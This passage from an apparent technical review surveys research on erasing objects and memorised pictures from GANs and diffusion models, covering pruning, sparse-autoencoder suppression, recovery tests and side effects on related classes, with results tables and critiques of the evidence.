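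*Erasing with Precision* (2025) looks for such failures by having a language model write prompts that should produce the target without naming it. The model is given its earlier attempts so that it can try something different. This is a harder test than repeating the target's name, but the prompts are still deliberate attempts to produce the target, whereas a prompt for an ordinary bedroom can produce a window without anyone trying to get one.

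Watermarks are closer to that case, because they can appear when nobody asks for them. *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that putting "watermark" in a Stable Diffusion prompt had little connection with whether one appeared. The attention map for the word also did not show where the watermarks were in the pictures. Windows are probably easier to control, since asking for one usually produces one, but watermarks show that a model can generate something without relying on the word for it.

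#### Tests on choices the prompt leaves open

Zaleska and colleagues again provide the most direct evidence on unprompted content. They compared shifting the activity after the self-attention layers with shifting it after the cross-attention layers in the same blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the distance from their target mix of people, so lower numbers are closer to the target.

| Attribute | No change | Shift after cross-attention | Shift after self-attention |
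|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 |

Shifting after self-attention worked better for all three attributes. This fits Zaleska and colleagues' suggestion that the choice starts in the random noise and self-attention spreads it across the picture. Cross-attention still had some effect, so the roles of the two are not completely separate.

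They also argue that the model uses a different mechanism when it makes a choice itself than when the prompt specifies that choice. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on the network's activity to distinguish the two kinds of run, for example when "a photo of a person" happened to produce a man and when "a photo of a man" did. The classifiers were between 56.8 and 88.9 per cent accurate on new examples, where chance is 50 per cent.

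This is weaker evidence for a separate mechanism than the comparison of layers is. The two kinds of run have different prompts, so a classifier might be detecting traces of the extra word, which could be there even if the model used much the same mechanism in both cases.

A test on SD-XL used the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which usually produced Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Shifting the activity in 20 selected self-attention layers towards Obama succeeded in 83 of 100 pictures, compared with 51 for 20 random layers and 91 for all 70. Shifting all 70 changed the rest of the picture more. Some pictures may have shown Obama anyway, so the 51 successes do not show that random layers had a large effect.

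None of these experiments measured whether an ordinary object appears when the prompt does not mention it. People's attributes and a president's identity are choices between alternatives, whereas a bedroom can have several windows or none. Neither Zarei and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues included household objects or parts of buildings among their categories.

A fairly simple experiment would give most cross-attention layers the prompt "a bedroom" and a chosen few "a windowless storeroom". The experimenter would count the pictures that still had a window and those that still showed a bedroom, then repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen layers. A second comparison would shift the activity in selected self-attention layers away from rooms with windows. This could show whether unprompted windows depend more on the text or on how the model turns noise into an image.

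## Pruning neurons and features, and whether the content comes back

Pruning permanently sets chosen weights or neurons to zero, whereas swapping prompts leaves the weights unchanged. Pruning therefore affects every picture, including a bedroom whose prompt never mentions a window. Of the methods for diffusion models, it is the closest to switching off channels in a GAN. However, a pruned model that has stopped drawing an object may still be able to draw it, so the removal may not be permanent.

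### Which weights does an object use?

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, prune the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model has 16 of these layers, and each processes a patch of the picture in two stages. The first stage turns the patch's numbers into a list of hidden activations, *h*. The second multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* to produce the layer's output. Chavhan and colleagues delete single entries of *W*. They call these entries "weight neurons", but each is only the connection between a hidden neuron and an output, a far smaller part than a GAN channel.

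Every entry gets a score:

*S*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × ‖*h*ⱼ‖,

where ‖*h*ⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of hidden neuron *j*'s squared activations over all the test prompts and patches. The score is high when a large weight is attached to a busy neuron. It comes from Wanda, a method that shrinks language models by deleting the weights with the lowest scores. ConceptPrune deletes weights with high scores instead.

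To find the weights for parachutes, Chavhan and colleagues compute each score twice, once with prompts such as "a parachute in a garden" and once with prompts such as "a garden". They delete a weight if it meets two conditions:

1. With the parachute prompts, its score is in the top 2 per cent of its row of the matrix.
2. Its score is higher with the parachute prompts than without them.

They check this at about the first ten of the 50 denoising steps and delete any weight that qualifies in at least one.

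The second condition is weak because |*W*ᵢⱼ| is the same in both scores, so a weight passes if hidden neuron *j* is more active with the parachute by any margin. In an invented example, a weight of 0.5 is attached to a neuron whose activity is 8 with parachutes and 3 without, which gives scores of 4 and 1.5. A weight of 2 on a neuron with activities of 6 and 5.9 scores 12 and 11.8. Both weights pass, and the second ranks higher in its row even though its neuron is almost as active without parachutes. The method can therefore delete general-purpose weights along with parachute-specific ones.

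It deletes under 3 per cent of the entries in these matrices, or about 0.12 per cent of the whole model. Chavhan and colleagues tested ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and golf balls, and generated 500 pictures of each. After pruning, an image classifier ranked the erased class first in an average of 1.8 per cent of pictures, and in no more than 6.9 per cent for any class. The classifier's accuracy on the other classes averaged 80.4 per cent.

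These are strong results, but UCE scored 2.7 and 80.2 per cent on the same test without looking for neurons. It uses a formula to rewrite the cross-attention weights. Successfully erasing an object is therefore weak evidence that a method found where the model produces it.

A reverse experiment by Chavhan and colleagues is more informative. They found the weights for Van Gogh's style, then pruned the weights with the opposite pattern, which scored higher when his name was not in the prompt. In their example pictures, the object disappeared and the style survived. This is some evidence that the two sets of weights have different functions, but it comes from a few pictures and concerns a style rather than an object class.

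The classifier also makes erasure look easier than it is. It has 1,000 labels, so erasure counts as successful even if a spaniel only turns into a similar breed. And it labels the whole picture, so it would be of little use for detecting a window in the background.

Finding the weights for windows would also be difficult. If the model draws windows for both "a bedroom with a window" and "a bedroom", the neurons that help to draw them will be about equally active for both prompts, so comparing the two would reveal little. The second prompt would have to produce a scene without windows, such as a beach or a cave, but then the comparison would also pick up weights for walls and furniture.

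### From neurons to features

A different approach is to translate a layer's activations into parts that are easier to interpret, and remove some of those. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-describes activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one on a cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion, where each of 16 by 16 positions has 1,280 numbers. If *x* is the list of numbers at one position, the autoencoder computes

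*z* = TopK(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*)),

*x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*,

where TopK keeps the largest few values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Since the autoencoder has to rebuild 1,280 numbers from a few active features, it tends to learn features that capture recurring patterns. Nobody specifies what the patterns should be.

To find the features for an object, Cywiński and Deja compare prompts with and without it:

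score of feature *i* = *μ*ᵢ(with) / Σ *μ*ⱼ(with) − *μ*ᵢ(without) / Σ *μ*ⱼ(without),

where *μ* is a feature's average activation. A feature scores highly if it accounts for a larger share of the total activation when the object is present. Most features score close to zero, and Cywiński and Deja suppress the few with the highest scores while the model runs.

They don't simply set these features to zero, however. They multiply them by a negative number. Each feature has a fixed direction *d*ᵢ, a column of *W*_d, and contributes *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ to the activations. Multiplying *z*ᵢ by −*c* changes the activations by

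−*cz*ᵢ*d*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ = −(1 + *c*)*z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

When *c* is 0, this is ordinary ablation and subtracts exactly what the feature contributed. When *c* is 9, it subtracts ten times as much. Subtracting that much could make an object vanish even if the feature normally contributed little to it. The result would show that the direction can be used to suppress the object, which is weaker than showing that the model relies on the feature to draw it.

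Cywiński and Deja report better results than earlier methods on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 styles. Like other methods of this type, theirs leaves the model's own weights unchanged. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the autoencoder with concept labels but still intervenes only while the model is running, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes the approach as acting on activations without changing the model's parameters. Anyone with a copy of the model can therefore bring the object back by detaching the autoencoder.

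Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, try to make the removal permanent. They use existing autoencoders for four cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SD-XL that needs one to four steps. They pick the block with the highest-scoring feature for the object, suppress that feature and any others that score at least a fifth as high, and record the block's altered output. They then fine-tune the block to produce that output without the autoencoder, which they discard. This changes the weights of one block, which holds about 14 per cent of the U-Net's parameters, but doesn't delete any part of the network.

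The suppression is again far stronger than ablation. The multiplier for the top feature is −9 for churches and −5 for parachutes on SDXL-Turbo, and −120 for parachutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

#### Churches and parachutes

Xiahou and colleagues also ran ConceptPrune and SAeUron on the same models. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector no longer found the object. The number in brackets is the FID between the edited and original models' pictures of other things. A lower FID means the edit changed those pictures less.

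| Model | Object | ConceptPrune | SAeUron | Concept Acupuncturist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, one step | church | 26% (21) | 50% (19) | 84% (20) |
| SDXL-Turbo, one step | parachute | 15% (21) | 34% (30) | 46% (22) |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | church | 22% (28) | 20% (21) | 70% (22) |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | parachute | 21% (30) | 18% (22) | 46% (23) |
| SD-XL | church | 42% (225) | 20% (21) | 64% (41) |
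| SD-XL | parachute | 76% (122) | 48% (114) | 100% (45) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | church | 28% (70) | 98% (268) | 96% (73) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | parachute | 26% (76) | 92% (270) | 98% (92) |

ConceptPrune does much worse here than in its own paper. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a close relative of the model Chavhan and colleagues used, about seven in ten pictures still had the church or parachute. The prompts and detector differed, and a competing team ran the method, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. But the gap is large enough that the 1.8 per cent figure shouldn't be taken as a general success rate for pruning.

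SAeUron removed nearly all the churches and parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its FIDs of about 270 suggest that it also badly damaged the rest of the model's output. Badly damaged images are unlikely to contain any recognizable object, so the high success rates are weak evidence that SAeUron can remove a class selectively.

Even the best method left parachutes in more than half of SDXL-Turbo's pictures. Part of the difficulty may be that objects such as parachutes and churches are spread over several features. Suppressing a single feature removed nudity from SDXL-Turbo's pictures, but suppressing any one of the five most active church features did not remove the church. The full search selected eight features for churches and nine for parachutes. Xiahou and colleagues speculate that a church needs more features because it has several distinct parts, such as spires and walls. By that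 reasoning a window might need fewer, although the windows of a cathedral, a kitchen and an office tower look quite different.

#### Do single neurons serve several concepts?

Xiahou and colleagues argue that pruning neurons is imprecise because one neuron can contribute to several unrelated concepts. If the same neuron is active for churches and for castles, deleting it to remove churches will also affect castles. A sparse autoencoder might avoid this by separating the two concepts into different features.

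They cite earlier research for the general claim and point to the loss of picture quality after pruning, but they don't test individual neurons. Their FIDs support the argument unevenly. On SD-XL, ConceptPrune changed other pictures far more than Concept Acupuncturist did. On SDXL-Turbo with one step, the two methods changed other pictures by almost the same amount. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ConceptPrune changed other pictures slightly less, but it also removed far fewer objects. The heavy damage to SD-XL could come from neurons with several uses, but also from pruning too many weights or from settings that did not suit that model.

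They also compare which features are active before and after each edit, and ConceptPrune scores poorly on that test. But the test uses the same kind of autoencoder features that guided their own method, and they acknowledge that this may favour it.

### Avoiding an object or losing the ability to draw it

A pruned model might draw an empty garden when asked for a parachute in a garden. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that this is poor evidence of deletion, because a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters. The model may still be able to draw parachutes but no longer respond to the word.

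They distinguish two ways an edit could work. It could steer the model away from the concept but leave intact the ability to draw it, or it could make pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input. To tell these apart, they tested several erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. They looked for inputs that would bring the concept back, and they also had the original model run the first few of 50 denoising steps before the edited model took over. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept.

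| Method | What it changes | Ordinary prompts | Other inputs | Original model runs 5 steps | Original model runs 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | cross-attention, by formula | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | cross-attention, by fine-tuning | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| ESD-u | U-Net, by fine-tuning | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | two-stage fine-tuning against recovery | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
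| Task vector | U-Net, by reversing training on the concept | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | directly lowers the concept's likelihood | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all six methods appear to remove the concept. With other inputs, it came back in about two-thirds of pictures or more for the two methods that changed only the cross-attention layers, and almost never for gradient ascent. The cross-attention edits seem to have broken the link between the word and the object while leaving intact most of the parts of the model that draw it. The methods also have different training goals, so the range of layers they change may not fully explain the difference. The methods that removed the concept more thoroughly did more harm to other concepts.

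The test that starts the edited model from an unfinished picture is harder to interpret because, as in causal tracing, that picture may already contain the rough shape of the object. A model that can complete a church from such a picture might still be unable to generate one from scratch.

Some concepts also returned without any change to the prompt. When Lu and colleagues added extra noise at each step and kept the best of several attempts, the classifier found the concept in 21.9 per cent of cases for UCE and 30.7 per cent for ESD-x. In one example, this method brought back a church that the searches for other inputs had failed to recover. A single failed attempt at recovery therefore does not prove that an object has gone.

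Lu and colleagues tested neither pruning nor sparse autoencoders. For pruning, the most thorough evidence on permanence comes from a different problem.

### Memorised pictures

For certain captions, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a training picture almost exactly, whatever random noise it starts from. These memorised pictures make a clear test of deletion because there is one known target to compare the output with. A network trained to detect copies can score their similarity, with 1 for an identical picture, and researchers usually count anything above 0.7 as a copy.

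#### Two claims about where they are

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, traced each memorised picture to a few neurons in the cross-attention layers. Their method, NeMo, first looks for neurons that respond unusually strongly to the caption. It measures this as

*z* = (*a* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *a* is the neuron's activation, and *μ* and *σ* are its average and standard deviation on captions that the model has not memorised. NeMo switches off the neurons with the most extreme values and keeps adding more until the copying stops. It then switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and drops from the list any that make no difference.

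For exact copies, the final list had a median of four neurons, and 28 of the pictures depended on only one. Switching off the listed neurons reduced the median similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.80. This control shows that the listed neurons matter for copying when the model receives the original caption.

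The final list can depend on the order in which NeMo tests the neurons, though. Suppose the copy appears only when neurons A and B are both active, and both are on the initial list. NeMo switches A back on, but the copy is still absent because B is off, so NeMo drops A from the list. It then switches B back on, the copy returns, and B stays on the list. If NeMo had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Switching off either neuron is enough to stop the copying.

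Some of the neurons are also involved in more than one picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues found one that they associate with pictures of people and another with podcast covers, and together these two account for 17 per cent of the exact copies in their set. This supports the idea that a neuron can have several uses more directly than the FIDs from Concept Acupuncturist do, although the pictures that share a neuron here are related.

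In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) claimed more broadly that one small set of feed-forward weights is responsible for memorised pictures in general. They used the ConceptPrune score to compare memorised captions with an empty prompt, and selected up to 1 per cent of the weights in each row. Ten different groups of ten captions led to very similar sets of weights. Pruning the weights found with one group also reduced copying for captions outside it.

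The result for new captions is useful evidence that the weights have a shared role in copying. The overlap between groups is less informative because the comparison was with an empty prompt. A weight that responds to any text would turn up in every group, even if it had nothing to do with memorisation. Running the same search on ordinary captions would show how much of the overlap is due to such weights.

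The two studies place memorisation in different kinds of layer, yet both stopped the copying. These results could both be true if copying depends on a series of steps, since disrupting any one of them would stop it. Hintersdorf and colleagues similarly say that the neurons they found trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out.

#### The copies come back

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pruned models could still produce the memorised pictures. They pruned models with each method, then gave them inputs other than the original captions. Hintersdorf and Struppek, who led the work on NeMo, also co-wrote this study. The table shows the share of memorised pictures that a model copied in at least one of ten attempts.

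| Model | Pruning method | Before pruning | After pruning, original caption | After pruning, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | feed-forward weights | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | feed-forward weights | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Nearly every picture came back after NeMo. Pruning the feed-forward weights worked better, but more than half of the pictures were still recoverable from both models.

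A sufficiently specific input might make a model draw almost anything, so a recovered picture could come from the input rather than the weights. To test this, Kowalczuk and colleagues tried the same procedure on training pictures that the model had not memorised. The rate stayed at 0.00 in the main comparison and was 0.02 in a separate check. With about ten times the effort, they could make the model reproduce unmemorised pictures too. The evidence for retained content is therefore that memorised pictures come back much more easily than unmemorised ones, and this comparison holds only when both get the same effort.

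Pruning more did not solve the problem. When Kowalczuk and colleagues removed 10 per cent of the feed-forward weights instead of 1 per cent, the copies did not return, but the model's general output became much worse. When they repeated NeMo on the new inputs, they found more neurons to prune, but other inputs still produced the copies.

#### Are the pictures stored in a few weights?

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local, partly because the two methods choose different weights for the same picture. But the methods could not have chosen the same weights, since NeMo looks only at cross-attention layers and the other method only at feed-forward layers. The methods also favour different depths of the network, which is hard to interpret because a chain of steps could run through both depths.

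A comparison within each method is more useful. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran each method's search for weights separately on 100 inputs that all produced the same memorised picture. If a few weights stored the picture, the searches should have agreed closely. For the feed-forward method, the overlap between two searches (their IoU) was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's overlap was about 0.6 in the first layer, where it finds most of its neurons. It was above 0.8 in the others, but that figure is inflated because layers where NeMo finds nothing count as perfect agreement.

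An overlap of nearly 0.6 is far above the 0.005 or so expected from two random selections of 1 per cent of the weights. But the selections overlapped about as much for inputs for the same picture as for captions for different memorised pictures, so most of what the searches have in common isn't specific to one picture.

This is strong evidence that the pruned weights were not the only ones holding the picture, but weaker evidence that no small set of weights holds it. Both methods look for parts that are active when a particular input sets off the copying, so they may find the weights that lead from that input to the picture and miss a small set further along that stores it. Kowalczuk and colleagues removed the pictures by fine-tuning all of the model's weights, after which other inputs recovered only 2 per cent of them from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A lighter form of fine-tuning failed. This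 fits their view that the content is widely spread, but fine-tuning every weight can't show how many needed to change.

### Does the same apply to windows?

Kowalczuk and colleagues treat removing memorised pictures and removing object classes as separate problems. Deleting a memorised photograph of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, which deleting the whole class should prevent. Memorisation is also an unusual kind of learning, in which the model fits a single picture almost perfectly.

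There are still reasons to expect similar trouble with classes. ConceptPrune uses the same score as the feed-forward method that failed here, and some of its erased classes came back when Chavhan and colleagues tested four of them with prompts altered to recover the object. The parachute returned in 34.0 per cent of attempts, the church in 22.2 per cent, the tench (a fish) in 10.4 per cent and the garbage truck in none. These rates were mostly well below those for competing methods, so pruning did more than block a word, but it did not fully delete three of the four classes.

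The zero recovery rate for garbage trucks may understate how much of the content remains, because a low rate can mean either that the content is gone or that the test was too weak to find it. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried the same kind of altered prompt on the pruned memorised pictures and recovered none, although their other inputs recovered most of them.

After ConceptPrune, SDXL-Turbo run with four steps still produced parachutes in 78.8 per cent of pictures from ordinary prompts, but in only 12.5 per cent of attempts with altered prompts. The lower figure is not good evidence of robust removal because the altered prompts were a weak test. They came from a different model and produced a parachute only 29.2 per cent of the time even on the unedited SDXL-Turbo.

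Recovering a class is also harder to interpret than recovering a photograph. An input might lead a model to draw a bright, framed rectangle, which a detector would label a window even if the model had lost everything specific to windows. In the photograph test, the unmemorised pictures guard against this mistake. A similar test for windows would need a class that the model never learned and that is about as easy to assemble from simple shapes.

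How much a recovery matters depends on the claim. If pruning stops windows from appearing under ordinary prompts, it has reduced them in the sense most users care about, even if an unusual input brings them back. But that recovery would be strong evidence against the claim that the pruned weights held the model's ability to draw windows.

The GANs in the 2018 experiments took lists of random numbers as input instead of prompts, but a similar test is possible. One could switch off the 20 window channels and search for lists that still produce a conference room with a window. Some probably exist, since switching off those channels removed most of the window pixels but not all.

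## What happens to the rest of the image

Making a whole layer of a GAN output zeros removes every window from a generated bedroom, but it destroys the rest of the bedroom too. Removing only the windows is harder, because the pixels outside them should stay the same and something plausible, such as a wall, should fill the gaps. Across many images, other classes such as beds and lamps should also appear as often as before.

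No ablation can meet these conditions exactly. A window lights the room, so removing it should change some pixels elsewhere. Whatever fills the gap also becomes more common, as paintings did in some of the 2018 scenes. The conditions are still worth separating because most experiments check only one or two of them.

### Walls behind the trees

The best evidence of clean removal in a GAN comes from pictures of churches. When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 tree channels in 2020, the pictures looked about as realistic as before and the buildings stayed the same. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the new picture showed the walls and windows behind it. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed details of the building that the original picture did not show.

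Another possibility is that the later layers filled in the wall only after the tree was removed. The newly visible window must come from the 492 channels that stayed on, but those channels cover the whole picture. The cells behind the tree might already have held values for a window, or the later layers might have extended the pattern of the visible wall next to the tree. One could test this by replacing the 492 channels' values in the cells behind the tree with values from a different church. If the window changed to match the second church, its details came from those cells.

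Bau and colleagues measured the loss of tree pixels, but they gave only examples to support their claim that buildings were unchanged. To test that claim, it would be fairer to count building pixels only where the original image showed no tree. Removing a tree exposes more wall, so the total number of building pixels should rise even if the original walls have not changed.

### Switching off channels at random

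Switching off any 20 channels might do some damage, whatever they match. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2018 as part of an experiment on visual flaws. For each of the 512 channels in the fourth layer, they looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, in which that channel was most active. They took about ten minutes to pick 20 channels whose pictures had obvious flaws, then switched those channels off. For comparison, they also switched off 20 channels chosen at random.

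They measured the FID between 50,000 real photographs and 10,000 generated pictures in which the flawed channels were highly active. They also collected 20,000 human judgements of whether the altered or original picture looked more realistic. Bau and colleagues report the same experiment with different numbers in *On the Units of GANs*, without explaining the difference.

| Measure | *GAN Dissection* | *On the Units of GANs* |
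|---|---|---|
| FID, original pictures | 43.16 | 52.87 |
| FID, 20 artefact channels off | 27.14 | 32.11 |
| FID, 20 random channels off | 43.17 | 52.27 |
| Preferred to original, artefact channels off | 72.4% | 79.0% |
| Preferred to original, random channels off | 49.9% | 50.8% |

The main result is similar in both versions. Switching off the artefact channels lowered FID by 37 per cent in one and 39 per cent in the other, while switching off random channels made almost no difference. Switching off 20 channels therefore does not necessarily make this generator's images less realistic. If switching off window channels did raise FID, the number of channels alone would not explain the rise well.

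The random channels may have been a weak control, though. The pictures were chosen because the artefact channels were highly active in them, while many of the random channels may have been nearly inactive, and setting a nearly inactive channel to zero changes little. Window channels are presumably active in pictures with windows, so a stricter control would use random channels that are equally active in those pictures.

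Bau and colleagues also write that the "artifact-free pixels stay the same". Their example pictures support this claim, but neither measure in the table tests it. A preference of 49.9 per cent means people found the altered pictures as realistic as the originals. They might have given the same answer if every picture had turned into a different, equally realistic room.

### How a room can change while FID stays the same

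A large rise in FID, as when Jiang and colleagues applied their prompt swap to everyday captions, is a clear sign of damage to the rest of the image, but a stable FID is weaker evidence that the rest is unharmed.

Suppose that half of a generator's rooms have a lamp on the left of the sofa and half have it on the right, whatever else is in the room. An ablation moves every lamp to the other side. Code the left as −1 and the right as +1. Before and after the ablation, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so this feature adds

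(0 − 0)² + 1 + 1 − 2√(1 × 1) = 0

to the FID between the two sets. Yet the lamp has moved in every picture, and the average squared change is 2² = 4.

A paired measure would detect this because it compares each picture with its own altered version. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) generates pictures from the edited and unedited models with the same prompts and random starts, then compares each pair using LPIPS, which passes both pictures through an image-recognition network and adds up the differences in the network's internal responses. Identical pictures score zero, and the score would rise if the lamp moved.

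FID and LPIPS do not show which objects have become rarer. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) offers the Fréchet Segmentation Distance for this purpose. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), the method segments every picture and measures the area that each object class covers. It then compares the means and covariances of these areas across two sets of pictures, much as FID does with its own features.

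The original study used the distance to compare generators with real photographs, and found that a bedroom generator left out many people, cushions, carpets and lamps. The same calculation could compare a generator with its ablated version, with windows left out of the list of classes. Comparing two random samples from the unaltered generator would show how much the distance varies by chance. The distance would still not register the lamps that changed sides, since their total area would be the same, so a paired measure would also be needed.

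### Erasing a cat and asking for a tiger

Researchers usually check text-to-image models for damage by calculating FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to choose the captions, and itself uses 10,000 for some concepts and 480 for others. A bigger problem is that few everyday captions mention anything similar to the erased object. If erasing cats also left a model unable to draw tigers, the model might still score well on captions about kitchens and buses.

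Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested these near neighbours directly in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, using five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one group of tests, they erased an animal such as a cat and prompted the model for similar ones, such as a tiger or a lynx. In another, they erased one half of a familiar pair and prompted the model for the other half, such as the key after erasing "lock" or the saucer after erasing "cup". They used more than ten prompts for each concept and ten random starts for each prompt.

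UCE and ESD also appeared in the earlier tests of whether erased objects come back. Of the other methods, MACE combines a formula for the cross-attention weights with small trained modules, Receler adds small "eraser" layers after cross-attention, and AdvUnlearn trains against prompts designed to recover the concept. The table shows how often CLIP, used as a classifier, recognised the object in question. The column for the erased object comes from the tests with similar animals.

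| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Paired objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 57.5% |

UCE did the least harm to similar animals, but it left the erased animal in about four pictures out of ten. The other four methods removed the erased animal more often but lost roughly 20 percentage points on similar animals. The losses on paired objects matter more for windows. A lock and a key do not look much alike, so the damage extends beyond things that a classifier might confuse. Erasing windows could damage curtains and blinds in the same way.

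Erasing one class can make pictures of related classes worse even when their subjects are still recognisable. Amara and colleagues also used a network trained on human ratings to score visible flaws, with higher scores for cleaner pictures. After they erased cats with UCE, the score for related animals such as tigers fell from 87.7 to 72.4, slightly lower than with MACE or AdvUnlearn. In a small study, 11 people each compared 50 pairs of pictures and mostly preferred the originals for quality and lack of distortion.

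An obvious remedy is to specify which neighbours the method should protect. When Amara and colleagues erased cats while protecting tigers and panthers, the tigers improved but some flaws remained. As they added similar animals to the protected list, the cats increasingly came back. Protecting houses, elephants and boats did not prevent the flaws. These results come from example pictures, but they suggest that protecting doors and mirrors while erasing windows could let some windows return.

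#### Blue couches and wooden birds

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) used a larger and more regular set of prompts in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They took 79 everyday objects and described each with one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or left out any of these. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They generated four pictures per prompt, with the same random starts before and after erasure.

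Before erasure, CLIP detected the requested concept in 92.2 per cent of pictures that the methods were supposed to leave alone. Afterwards the figure was 66.9 per cent for UCE and between 53.3 and 57.6 per cent for the other five methods. Three other recognition models gave similar results. The drop was larger for concepts closer to the erased one. After Saha and colleagues erased "blue couch", for example, none of the methods could produce a blue chair.

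These losses are larger than those in the tests by Amara and colleagues, even for methods tested in both. This may be partly because the prompts overlap. "Small red wooden car" shares words with many other prompts in the set, so an edit aimed at one combination can easily affect another.

Saha and colleagues also tested prompts that name the erased object together with something else, such as "a wooden bench and a bird". The second object wrongly took on the first one's attribute in 35.0 per cent of pictures from the unedited model, and in 52.1 to 61.1 per cent after erasure. In one example, the bench was gone and the bird was made of wood.

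The bird may have turned wooden because the prompt still contained the word "wooden" and, with the bench gone, only the bird was left for it to describe. Attention maps for the example fit this explanation, since the attention for "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird. The edit therefore need not have damaged the model's ability to draw birds, but the result is just as unwelcome to a user. Erasing "window" from "a round window and a mirror" could plausibly give a round mirror.

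#### Is the neighbour related or just fragile?

A class can get worse after an erasure even if it has no special connection to what was erased. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured how erasing each concept in a set affected all the others. Two of them, the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure on a church roof that holds bells), got worse whatever was erased. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two concepts that got worse whatever was erased were the bell cote and the projector.

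A drop in curtains after erasing windows would therefore need to be compared with the drop after erasing something unrelated, such as bananas. If the two drops were equally large, the model probably draws curtains poorly to begin with, and the result is weak evidence that erasing windows in particular affects curtains.

#### Newer methods and models

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and some newer methods do better. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) used the same model to test a method designed to protect concepts closely related to the target. They erased ten dog breeds at once and checked the other breeds in their set. With UCE, a classifier recognised the erased breeds in 3.6 per cent of pictures, but the remaining breeds in only 10.2 per cent. With the new method, it recognised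 the remaining breeds in 91.9 per cent, but the erased breeds in 26.8 per cent.

*OPSD-Erase* (2026) reports removing ten objects together from Z-Image, a newer generator, by turning each into a chosen substitute, such as a candle into a flashlight or an umbrella into a sword. It also reports general quality scores close to the original model's. Those scores are encouraging for everyday pictures, but they do not measure what happened to related objects such as candlesticks or raincoats. *GRACE* (2026) addresses this by calculating FID separately for general captions, near neighbours and the broader category.

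All these methods also differ from switching off 20 GAN channels. Most change weights through training or a formula, and the prompt can contribute to the damage. Pruning is closer to switching off channels, and *ActErase* (2026) compares it with other methods on the object classes from the ConceptPrune study. It found that ConceptPrune erased objects only to a limited extent, while STEREO removed them effectively but did considerable harm to other objects. Removing more of the target often does more damage elsewhere, but Shi and colleagues' results show that the amount of damage varies a great deal between methods.

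### Comparing the picture outside the object

Erasing cats may affect pictures of tigers, but it may also affect the rest of a picture whose prompt includes a cat. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) measures whether the other items in the prompt still appear, which it calls selective alignment. It has a vision-language model answer a question about each remaining item and counts how many are present. If windows were erased and the prompt was "a bedroom with a window, a red rug and two chairs", it would check for the rug and the chairs. It would not detect a change in the rug's pattern or the loss of a bookcase that the prompt never mentioned.

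*Mosaic* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks test each erased concept on separate pictures, and introduces prompts that put two or three targets in one scene. These scenes are closer to a picture of an ordinary room, where windows appear alongside many other things.

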